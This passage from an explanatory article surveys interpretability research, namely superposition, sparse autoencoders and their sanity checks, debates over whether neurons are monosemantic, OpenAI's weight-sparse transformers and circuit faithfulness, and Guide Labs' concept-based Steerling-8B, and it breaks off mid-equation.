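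Their other comparisons gave mixed results. Batch normalization, a technique that rescales the numbers in each layer to speed up training, raised accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 percent but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Tripling the last layer to 768 units produced many more detectors but lowered accuracy by half a point. These two results look like a trade-off, though the differences in accuracy are very small. Across architectures the pattern was the opposite. ResNet, the deepest and generally the most accurate of four well-known networks, had the most detectors, and AlexNet had the fewest. ResNet's last layer is also wider, which gives it more units that could become detectors, but widening AlexNet further, to 2,048 units, hardly added any new concepts. This fits the middle of Olah's curve, where stronger networks form cleaner concepts.

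### More features than units

The hardest case for labelling is a network with more features than units, because then no rotation can give every feature a unit of its own. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks get into this situation routinely, by assigning each feature a direction in the representation. For a representation x, the hypothesis is that

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where the f's are the directions, there are many more of them than x has entries, and nearly all of the strengths a are zero for any one input.

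Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). To recover a feature, a later layer multiplies the representation by that feature's direction, entry by entry, adds up the products, and sets the sum to zero if it is negative.

| Active features | Representation | Reading for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
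| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered perfectly, but two active together are recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. The scheme therefore works well only if features are rarely active together. Packing features more tightly makes the errors worse. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes five concepts stored in two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together can be read as "apple" because their directions lie on either side of the "apple" direction and add up to a vector that points along it.

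The two numbers are hard to interpret separately. The first is −0.5 when B is active and also when C is active, so it seems to respond to two unrelated things. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. The best-known example is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Real models use far more than two dimensions. Even the small language model Gemma 2 2B uses representations of 2,304 numbers. Two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about ±0.02 (0 means perpendicular, 1 means the same direction), so a great many features can share the space with little interference.

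### Sparse autoencoders

If the hypothesis is right, an investigator should look for the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find them. Researchers run text through the language model, save the representations x at one layer, and train the autoencoder to rebuild each x from a few entries in a large dictionary:

z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d z + b_d.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list z has one entry per dictionary feature, and each column of W_d is one feature's direction. Training minimises the average of

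‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second penalises activity, much as CORELS adds a penalty of λ for every rule. Without that penalty the answer would be arbitrary, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can represent the same x in infinitely many ways. In the example above, (1, 0) is A at strength 1, but it is also A at strength 2 plus B and C at strength 1 each. The second version has four times the penalty. Some newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries. TopK is the simplest of these.

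Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) recount in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology in small models in 2023, and then trained autoencoders on models as large as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Anthropic also found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude. When its researchers artificially increased that feature's activation, the model brought the bridge into its answers even when it was irrelevant, according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*. This is better evidence for the feature's label than a list of matching texts, because changing the feature changed the output as one would expect from the label, but it doesn't establish that the label covers everything the feature does.

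On closer inspection, features often fit their labels less well than expected. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a September 2026 survey by Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a feature that researchers had labelled "God", which might also activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no apparent connection. Practical uses such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

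### Do the dictionaries contain the model's own features?

Autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features, although they should find the same ones if the model has one true list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. With about 131,000 dictionary features on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features turned up under different seeds. TopK autoencoders depended on the seed more than those trained with a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the representations but should not be taken as a complete list of what the model uses.

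The other 70 percent may matter less than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing the representations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface details of the text, and each contributed little. They also tended to lie in the same lower-dimensional regions from run to run. Two runs could thus produce the same plane but different axes within it, as in the rotation test. The region therefore reflects something real about the model, but this gives no reason to trust the label on any one axis.

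Korznikov and colleagues raised a more basic doubt by testing autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. They created 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions and built each representation from about 20 active features. They then gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three types recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), although they explained about 67 percent of the variance in the data. An explained variance of 100 percent means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

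In real models, some features are much more common than others. When the artificial features varied in frequency in this way, TopK recovered 43 percent of them and the other types 7 to 9 percent, nearly all among the most common. Explained variance was 71 percent, which would normally be considered decent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct representations fairly well from parts that don't match the true features. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in a real model, and Korznikov and colleagues expect a more realistic test to be harder.

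The true features of real representations are unknown, so the researchers built deliberately handicapped autoencoders for comparison. One had random directions in its dictionary that training could not change. Another had random encoder weights, which, together with a threshold, determine the inputs a feature responds to. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions started at random and could move only a limited distance. If the usual tests detect real features, the handicapped versions should do badly on them.

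Autoencoders with frozen or soft-frozen random directions mostly did as well as fully trained ones. One test picks the single dictionary feature that best tracks a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, and measures how well it predicts that concept. On Gemma 2 2B, the frozen autoencoder scored 0.70 at one setting, the same as a fully trained one. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by luck. In another test, researchers swap feature values between "Paris" and "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.72 to 0.74, and the soft-frozen one scored up to 0.78.

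"Random" is too strong a word for the soft-frozen directions, though. They had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which still allows a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to the start, so training could still learn a good deal. The version with fully frozen directions is a cleaner comparison, and it did worse on some measures. It scored 0.57 to 0.62 on the Paris test, and in one comparison it explained 58 percent of the variance, against 85 percent for the full autoencoder. Trained dictionaries do contain something that random ones lack, but several of the standard scores measure it poorly. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

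### Back to single neurons

Researchers had turned to dictionaries because single neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. In a language model, "neuron" usually means a unit in one of the MLP blocks, which alternate with the attention blocks that move information between words. Each neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that later layers read. In most recent models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and researchers call these two sides its poles.

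Early in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that an explanation in terms of neurons needs no more parts than one in terms of autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verb agreed with its subject. (OpenAI had meanwhile tried to get simpler circuits by training models with most weights set to zero.)

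In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made a much broader claim. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to discover the cat-and-car neuron. When he looked at its pictures again, he decided that it detected V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements and found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, where he had once found almost none. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars of every kind, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated things. The improvements are meant to help deep networks learn, so this is another case in which interpretability and performance rose together.

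From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4 percent. He attributes the offshoots to growth during training. For example, one neuron that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

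Cammarata writes that the estimate depends on judgements about what counts as one job and how weak an activation can be before it no longer matters. Counting poles separately also raises the estimate, because a neuron with one job on its positive side and an unrelated one on its negative side counts as two clean poles. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

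The improvement since 2023 is large, but smaller than the most quoted comparison suggests. Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI rated 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, and enthusiasts compare that with the new 90 percent. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the 1.7 percent came from GPT-2 XL, a much older model. When Cammarata retested that model with modern AI tools, he judged that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Sampling error on that figure is about two percentage points. The bigger uncertainty is how much of the rise from 1.7 to 70 percent comes from better tools and how much from a more generous standard.

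In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report tests that depend less on taste. On each word, they kept only the strongest 7.8 percent of neuron activations in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. They also traced which earlier parts of the network drive a neuron and which later parts use it, and grouped these connections into distinct roles. Most neurons had only one role, or one that mattered far more than the others. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

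The 7.8 percent does not carry over to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep per word to stay within the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share was 37.9 percent for the smallest model and 21.5 percent for the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per word. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a person following a single prediction would have more to read in the larger model.

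In work from Anthropic, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output, not only what activates it. It uses the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens takes a direction at one layer, estimates how a small push along it would change the final layer, and converts that change into scores for words. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, because it fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron raises the score for "John".

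Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata's 90 percent is the share of poles that have one job across many inputs, so this result does not confirm it. A neuron that did one job on one text and an unrelated job on another would pass Shone and Dunlap's test both times. They also found that getting a model to state a fact wrongly usually takes changes to many neurons, though most of these represent something related to the fact. In a follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons they had picked out as detectors of harmful text usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

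### Can both be right?

Cammarata thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for the mess in InceptionV1. Even if he is right about neurons generally, superposition could still occur elsewhere in a language model, and arithmetic suggests that it does. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and each adds its own fixed direction to a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. At most 1,600 directions can be perpendicular to one another. Even if every neuron had exactly one function, the residual stream would have to hold 192 times as many directions as it has dimensions, as in the three-feature example but on a larger scale.

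Neurons may also be cleaner than the residual stream because the non-linear function in an MLP block acts on each neuron separately, so which features share a neuron affects the network's computation. No comparable function acts on the separate entries of the residual stream, so rotating it and adjusting the weights that read and write it to match would make almost no difference. Korznikov and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream, so their results and Cammarata's are largely about different objects. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, also expects researchers to need different tools for the residual stream, the neurons and the attention blocks, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

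Weak activations could further reconcile the two views, because interference between features would appear mainly as small, unwanted activity, while Cammarata's figures mostly concern strong activity. The result from Tigges and colleagues suggests that weak activity has little effect on the average prediction in their model. But an average can hide the rare cases that worry people who check models for safety. Nanda raises a similar objection in Hindustan Times. A neuron for pointed objects could be harmless alone but form part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with another neuron.

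The clearest evidence against Cammarata's view would be a circuit in which later layers use a feature represented by a combination of neurons whose individual meanings are unrelated to it. In 2020 he and Olah thought they had found one in InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. He now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another example. This is some evidence against the older view, though researchers who have switched to dictionaries may not have looked hard for one.

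### Names from the strongest examples

To name a neuron or dictionary feature, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, often text like its training data, and collect the passages that activate the unit most. A language model now usually describes what the passages have in common. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages per feature.

The label given to a unit can depend on the text used to test it. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model from Google, and found that the examples that activated a neuron most strongly could suggest one simple concept in one data set and a different concept in another. Any data set covers only a narrow part of the language, so a unit that responds to something broad will look specific if the data set contains only one kind of example.

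Picking the strongest examples narrows the view further. If a unit is active on 10,000 passages, the top 15 are 0.15 percent of them, and the name may fit the rest badly, as with the "God" feature. The reverse mistake is also common. A unit can look like a jumble because the investigator missed what its examples share. Cammarata found a neuron in a large model that fired on "pr", on scrambled-looking web addresses and on some Bengali. The addresses contained words with "pr" when decoded, and so did the Bengali when translated. Network Dissection could not have found the V shape in the cat-and-car neuron, because its concepts include scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours but not shapes.

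Researchers now test a feature's name by checking how well it predicts which passages activate the feature. Korznikov and colleagues gave the name to a second copy of GPT-4o-mini, which had to tell 50 passages that activate the feature from 50 random ones. Random guessing gives a score of 0.50. Fully trained autoencoders averaged 0.90 and soft-frozen ones 0.88. Even with random encoder weights, about 30 percent of features scored above 0.70.

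A vague name can score highly on this test. Suppose a feature responds only to drug dosages but is named "medical text", and one random passage in 50 is medical. The judge matches the name to all 50 active passages and to one of the 50 random ones, for a score of 0.99. On a medical website, the same name would be wrong most of the time. A fairer test would include medical passages without dosages.

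Tigges and colleagues report 95 percent accuracy for their descriptions of neurons, including against random text. But if a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand and a judge has an error rate of 5 percent in both directions, only about 2 percent of the passages the judge flags would actually activate the neuron. Their other tests are more demanding. In one, they switched a neuron off where it would have fired strongly and replaced its activity, word by word, with values predicted from the description alone. This undid 73 percent of the damage that could be undone. In another, an AI agent used the description to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A description that passes these tests is faithful in a useful sense, at least for strong activations.

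An accurate description of what activates a neuron can still miss its function. The automatic description of the "John" neuron doesn't mention John, because it covers only the text that activates the neuron. Top examples are also a poor guide to where a unit came from. Someone who saw "do it yourself" among the strongest examples of Cammarata's neuron would have no reason to suspect that it began with "iy". Cammarata learned this by following neurons through training. Finding out which training text formed a given part requires experiments on the training itself, like those researchers have run on induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences.

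## OpenAI's transformers with most weights set to zero

Sparse autoencoders and neuron labels both try to untangle a network that has already been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to train networks that are less tangled to begin with. They used the transformer, the design of attention and MLP blocks behind most current language models, and kept most of its weights at exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

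A weight of zero means one number in the network has no direct effect on another. In an ordinary (dense) model whose residual stream has 2,048 numbers, or channels, every neuron takes input from all of them. OpenAI aimed to give each neuron only a few dozen connections, according to *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

Fewer connections should lead the model to keep each concept in one place. Suppose ten neurons use information about whether a string began with a single or a double quote. If that information is spread over 20 channels, reading it takes 200 weights, but if it is in one channel, reading it takes ten. When weights are scarce, training favours the second arrangement and discourages superposition, because separating features that share units takes many weights. Sparsity also makes single channels worth labelling, because rotating the residual stream,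 which is harmless in a dense model, would turn a few nonzero weights into many.

### How the training works

The full training set was about 35 billion tokens of Python code that OpenAI's own models had written. Each training step had two parts:

1. The optimiser updated the weights to lower the loss, as in any network.
2. In each weight matrix, the program kept the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.

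A weight set to zero still receives an update at the next step, and it becomes nonzero again if the update is large enough. The models started dense, and the limit on nonzero weights usually tightened over the first half of training. Where possible, the program also left every neuron at least four nonzero weights, because neurons with fewer tend to stop working.

One component was deliberately dense, a table that gave every token a score for following every other token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table had about 4.2 million entries. It is easy to read, and it meant the sparse weights did not have to store common token pairs.

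These models are interpretable by design only in part. The training rule fixes the number of connections but not where they go or what they represent, so people still have to work that out after training.

### Isolating the part that does one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some Python code. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quote, and another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that can still do the task. A circuit's nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a block reads or writes a residual channel, and its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes.

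The search gives every node an on-off switch. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data, a procedure called mean ablation. An optimiser then sets the switches to minimise

(loss on the task) + c × (number of nodes left on),

where c is the price of a node, much like the price of a rule in CORELS. Unlike CORELS, the search cannot prove that it has found the smallest circuit. It stops at a task loss of 0.15, which means a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer, since −log 0.86 ≈ 0.15. The measure of interpretability is the number of edges in the circuit, averaged over the 20 tasks with a geometric mean.

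### The circuit that closes a string

Suppose the model has read `print("hello` and must choose between `")` and `')`. The circuit for this choice has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. At the token that opens the string, residual channel 207 carries the information that it was a double quote, or channel 205 that it was a single one.
2. In the first MLP block, neuron 863 reads channel 207 and detects double quotes. Neuron 2790 reads channel 205 and detects single quotes.
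3. Both neurons write to channels 985 and 460. Channel 985 becomes positive for either kind of quote. Channel 460 becomes positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
4. In layer 10, attention head 82 uses channel 985 to find the opening quote and copies the content of channel 460 from there to the current token.
5. The head writes the result to channel 83, which raises the score of the matching closing quote.

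Step 4 depends on how attention works. The current token has a number called a query, and each earlier token has a key and a value. The head multiplies the query by each key, converts the products into shares that add up to 1, and averages the values using those shares. Here the query is nearly constant, and the key is high only at a quote. If the product is 10 at the opening quote and 0 at each of 20 other tokens (invented numbers), the quote's share is 99.9 percent. The average is then almost exactly the value at the quote, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote.

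The circuit still does the task when everything else in the model is frozen at its average, and freezing the circuit instead badly damages performance. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections lead to other parts of the model. Gao and colleagues looked at channel 83 across the whole training set. The head's output to that channel was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They say they picked this example because it was so clean, and that not all nodes are as clean.

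### The price of sparsity

To measure the trade-off, Gao and colleagues trained models with 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights and roughly 10 million to a billion weights in total. They plotted each model's loss on Python code against the average size of its circuits.

When the total size stayed the same, more zeros gave a higher loss and smaller circuits. This is the textbook trade-off, and unlike in DARPA's chart, it was measured, though only for one kind of model and one definition of interpretability. Increasing the total size improved both loss and circuit size. If a model keeps 0.9 million nonzero weights while growing from 10 million total weights to a billion, the nonzero share falls from 9 percent to 0.09 percent. Each neuron then has fewer connections, which makes circuits smaller, and training has many more places to put those connections, which lowers the loss. The researchers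 call the best combinations of loss and circuit size the capability–interpretability frontier, which improves as models get larger.

When a sparse and a dense model had about the same loss on Python, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Part of this gap comes from counting edges. A dense circuit in which 50 neurons read from 50 channels has 2,500 edges, however clearly each neuron represents one concept. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) counted nodes instead, using models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and by a smaller margin.

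The string circuit is also far smaller than the averages on the frontier chart, which run from roughly 500 to 4,000 edges. Gao and colleagues hand-picked the circuits they studied because those circuits seemed simple.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations a second, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Scattered nonzero weights don't fit those blocks, so the chip either multiplies many zeros or uses its slower units. With the same computing power, a sparse model would therefore be much weaker than a dense one. Larger models look better on the frontier partly because the chart doesn't account for the extra computing power they need.

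Gao and colleagues write that their method will not produce interpretable models as capable as the best dense ones. They would like to match the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, but had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists both this limit and the cost of training as unsolved.

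Limiting the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights produces a similar trade-off. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active at once. Given descriptions of 100 sampled neurons, GPT-4o-mini correctly predicted where they fire 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for a dense model with the same loss. The dense model reached that loss with 1,024 neurons per block, so making the neurons more readable required blocks eight times as wide.

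### Does a small circuit mean that someone understands the model?

Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) defends the proxy on the practical grounds that researchers can test a small circuit exhaustively. A computer can try deleting each of the 4,096 subsets of twelve nodes, but a hundred nodes have about 10³⁰ subsets, which is too many to test.

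Drori found that pruning can produce circuits that do a task differently from the full model, and even exhaustive tests of such circuits are of little use. In one experiment, Drori pruned a model for the nonsense task of continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95 percent accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned the task. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The nonsense circuit's larger size is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few.

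A second experiment showed that a circuit can behave differently from its model on new inputs. The model has to continue sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". In the examples used for pruning, one person was always male and the other female, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. These rules give different answers when both people are men or both are women. On such sentences, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the new sentences. These circuits are small and easy to read, but they fail the standard of faithfulness used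 for other explanations.

Part of the cause may be a step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each block uses it. Removing most nodes weakens the stream, so the rescaling magnifies what is left. When Drori held the scale at the full model's values, circuits with the same loss became much larger. But they didn't always generalise better, so the rescaling cannot be the only cause.

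Drori replaced deleted activations with zeros because this usually gave smaller circuits than the averages that Gao and colleagues used. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for something as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The OpenAI team's circuits also fall short of a stricter test, in which researchers replace a supposedly irrelevant node's value with one it has on other text, instead of its average. Drori criticizes the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training works. Still, the 16-fold figure depends on pruning, so it might not hold under a more faithful method.

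Understanding a circuit should let people predict something new about the full model. Gao and colleagues did this with the circuit that decides whether to close a Python list with `]` or `]]`. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head turns the average into a yes or no on whether to use `]]`. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.10, and one gives 0.05. But two in 60 tokens give only 0.03, so the circuit should close a long nested list as if it were flat. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment also made the sparse model close a flat list with `]]`.

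This is much better evidence of understanding than a count of edges, but it covers one narrow skill. The simplified circuit has only 4 edges, while its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts the account leaves out add another 1,217. Each of the three circuits the team interpreted took a researcher about a day, and OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained. The twenty tasks are easy, have two possible answers each, and are a small sample of what even these models do.

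How a network becomes sparse also matters, because having many zero weights doesn't guarantee that it is easy to understand. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examines an image transformer from which researchers removed weights after training. The remaining connections formed more distinct groups, but the computation did not become simpler.

### Bridges to dense models

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues would rather use them to explain existing dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with a pair of translators, called a bridge, before each attention and MLP block. One translator turns the dense model's representation into the sparse model's, and the other does the reverse. They also used hybrid runs, in which one model computes the first layers and the other computes the rest from the bridge's translation. They trained the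 output of these runs to match the dense model's.

To test the bridges, the team gave both models code with a double-quoted string. In the sparse model, they found a channel for the type of quote and worked out how its value would change for a single quote. They translated that difference through the bridge and added it to the dense model's representation. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, they altered a channel that shows whether a line begins with a word such as `if` or `while`. This made the dense model more likely to end the line with a colon, though the effect was weaker.

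The tests show that a label found in the sparse model can pick out a direction that controls the dense one, but not that the dense model computes the quote type in the same steps. Any method that finds the right direction would have the same effect. Two hand-picked examples in four-layer models are also very little evidence, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a way to make attention sparse in an existing dense model by training it further. Circuits for particular tasks then have up to 100 times fewer edges. The method avoids training a sparse model from scratch, but it leaves the weights dense.

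### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains how a model does one task, but its parts may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether a person can explain single weights across everything a model reads. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and gave those places to a language model. It wrote up to 100 short Python tests for when the weight matters, each based on the current token and its neighbours.

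They scored a test by switching the weight back on only where the test is true. The recovery score is

r = 1 − (loss with the weight on only there − normal loss) / (loss with the weight off − normal loss).

They computed the same score, v, for switching the weight on everywhere else. A weight counts as interpretable if a test that is true at no more than half of all positions gives an r of at least 0.75 and a v of at most 0.25. For one weight in the OpenAI model, the test is whether the current word is `import` or `from`. Switching the weight off raises the average loss by 0.0004. Switching it back on only at those two words removes essentially all of the increase, while switching it on everywhere else removes none.

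Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero weights from four models and checked the tests on text the language model had not seen. They repeated the check on ten separate text samples and kept only the weights whose scores were reliably high.

| Model | Interpretable on one sample | Reliably interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
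| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The abstract gives 12 to 31 percent for the sparse models, which matches neither column.) The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because both were trained on the same stories. OpenAI's models were trained on Python, and Pythia was trained on a wide mix of text. The reliable share is about six times as high in Drori's sparse model as in the other. But even in the best model, about 85 percent of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also conclude that "the great majority of parameters" in the sparse models have explanations, but this is true only because they count every zero as explained.

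The real share could be higher, because the tests cannot express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". One weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. The best test that used only the current token scored −0.98, because a quote mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. A test that could also use up to eight earlier tokens scored 0.83. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. A successful test predicts when a weight matters, but not what it contributes to the computation.

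The two weights that feed the quote-detecting neurons in the string circuit scored 0.99 and 0.98. This supports OpenAI's account of those neurons, and it comes from a different method applied to ordinary code instead of a hand-made task. Examining single weights can also help correct a neuron's label. One neuron in Drori's sparse model fires most strongly on words such as "said" and "whispered", so it could be labeled a detector of speech verbs. Its input weights show that it also responds negatively to "thought" and "believed", which a list of its strongest examples would not reveal.

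## Steerling-8B, a language model built around named concepts

Before training Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, the company Guide Labs drew up a list of about 33,000 named concepts. It then trained the model to make its predictions partly from these concepts, whereas researchers had to look for meanings in OpenAI's sparse models after training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B and argue that using the concepts reduces accuracy only slightly, even as models grow.

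Nearly all the evidence about Steerling-8B comes from its developer, Guide Labs, which also sells a product that gives users access to the model. Guide Labs calls itself a "product-focused research company" and introduced the product, Clarity, in June 2026. It has released the model's weights, so outsiders can test some of its claims.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020, for classification. The network first predicts named concepts c from the input x, and then predicts the answer y from the concepts alone:

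x → c → y.

A model that identifies birds might estimate wing colour and beak shape from a photograph, then choose a species from those estimates. If it gets the wing colour wrong, a person can correct that estimate and see whether the predicted species changes. Training the model requires labels for these concepts as well as for the species.

The bottleneck discards any information outside its list of named concepts. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that this often lowers accuracy. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) explains that named concepts rarely contain all the information a task needs. Hybrid designs recover accuracy by adding a side channel of unlabelled numbers, but the more the model relies on this channel, the less its concepts explain.

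A concept can also carry information beyond what its name describes, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose a network gives "sports" a value of 0.90 for texts about male athletes and 0.95 for texts about female ones. Both values mean that sports are present, but later weights can use the difference to infer gender. A person who explains an output by "sports" could predict the exact effect of changing that number and still be wrong about the reason for the output. Koh and colleagues reduced the problem by training the second stage on the true labels instead of the network's own estimates, so there is no training benefit to encoding extra information in those estimates.

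### Labels for a trillion tokens

Guide Labs made its own list of concepts because no existing list covered everything in a language model's training text. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million chunks of text, each about 150 tokens long (256 for code and mathematics). Software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, a language model named the clusters, and further rounds merged near-duplicates. This produced 33,732 labels, nearly all of them for topics, though about 80 describe tone. A smaller model then applied the labels to about 11 billion chunks.

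Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. Nine participants saw only the words that were unusually common in chunks with a given concept. In 55 percent of responses they found a recognisable idea, and in 17 percent they judged the words incoherent. Participants then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The language model's names scored 3.98 out of 5, names written by other participants 3.50, and the names of similar but different concepts 2.72.

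A well-named concept can still be assigned to the wrong chunks of text. When a language model rated the labels on held-out chunks, they averaged 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. Steerling therefore learned its concepts from fairly noisy labels. The labels also apply to whole chunks, so for most of training Steerling had no signal indicating which words in a chunk expressed a concept.

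### The exact sum behind each word

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It learns by filling in masked tokens, and it writes in blocks of 64 tokens that it can fill in any order. At each position, its 32 transformer layers produce a hidden state h, a representation of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would multiply h by a list of weights for each token in the vocabulary to get that token's logit. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

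h = k̂ + û + ε.

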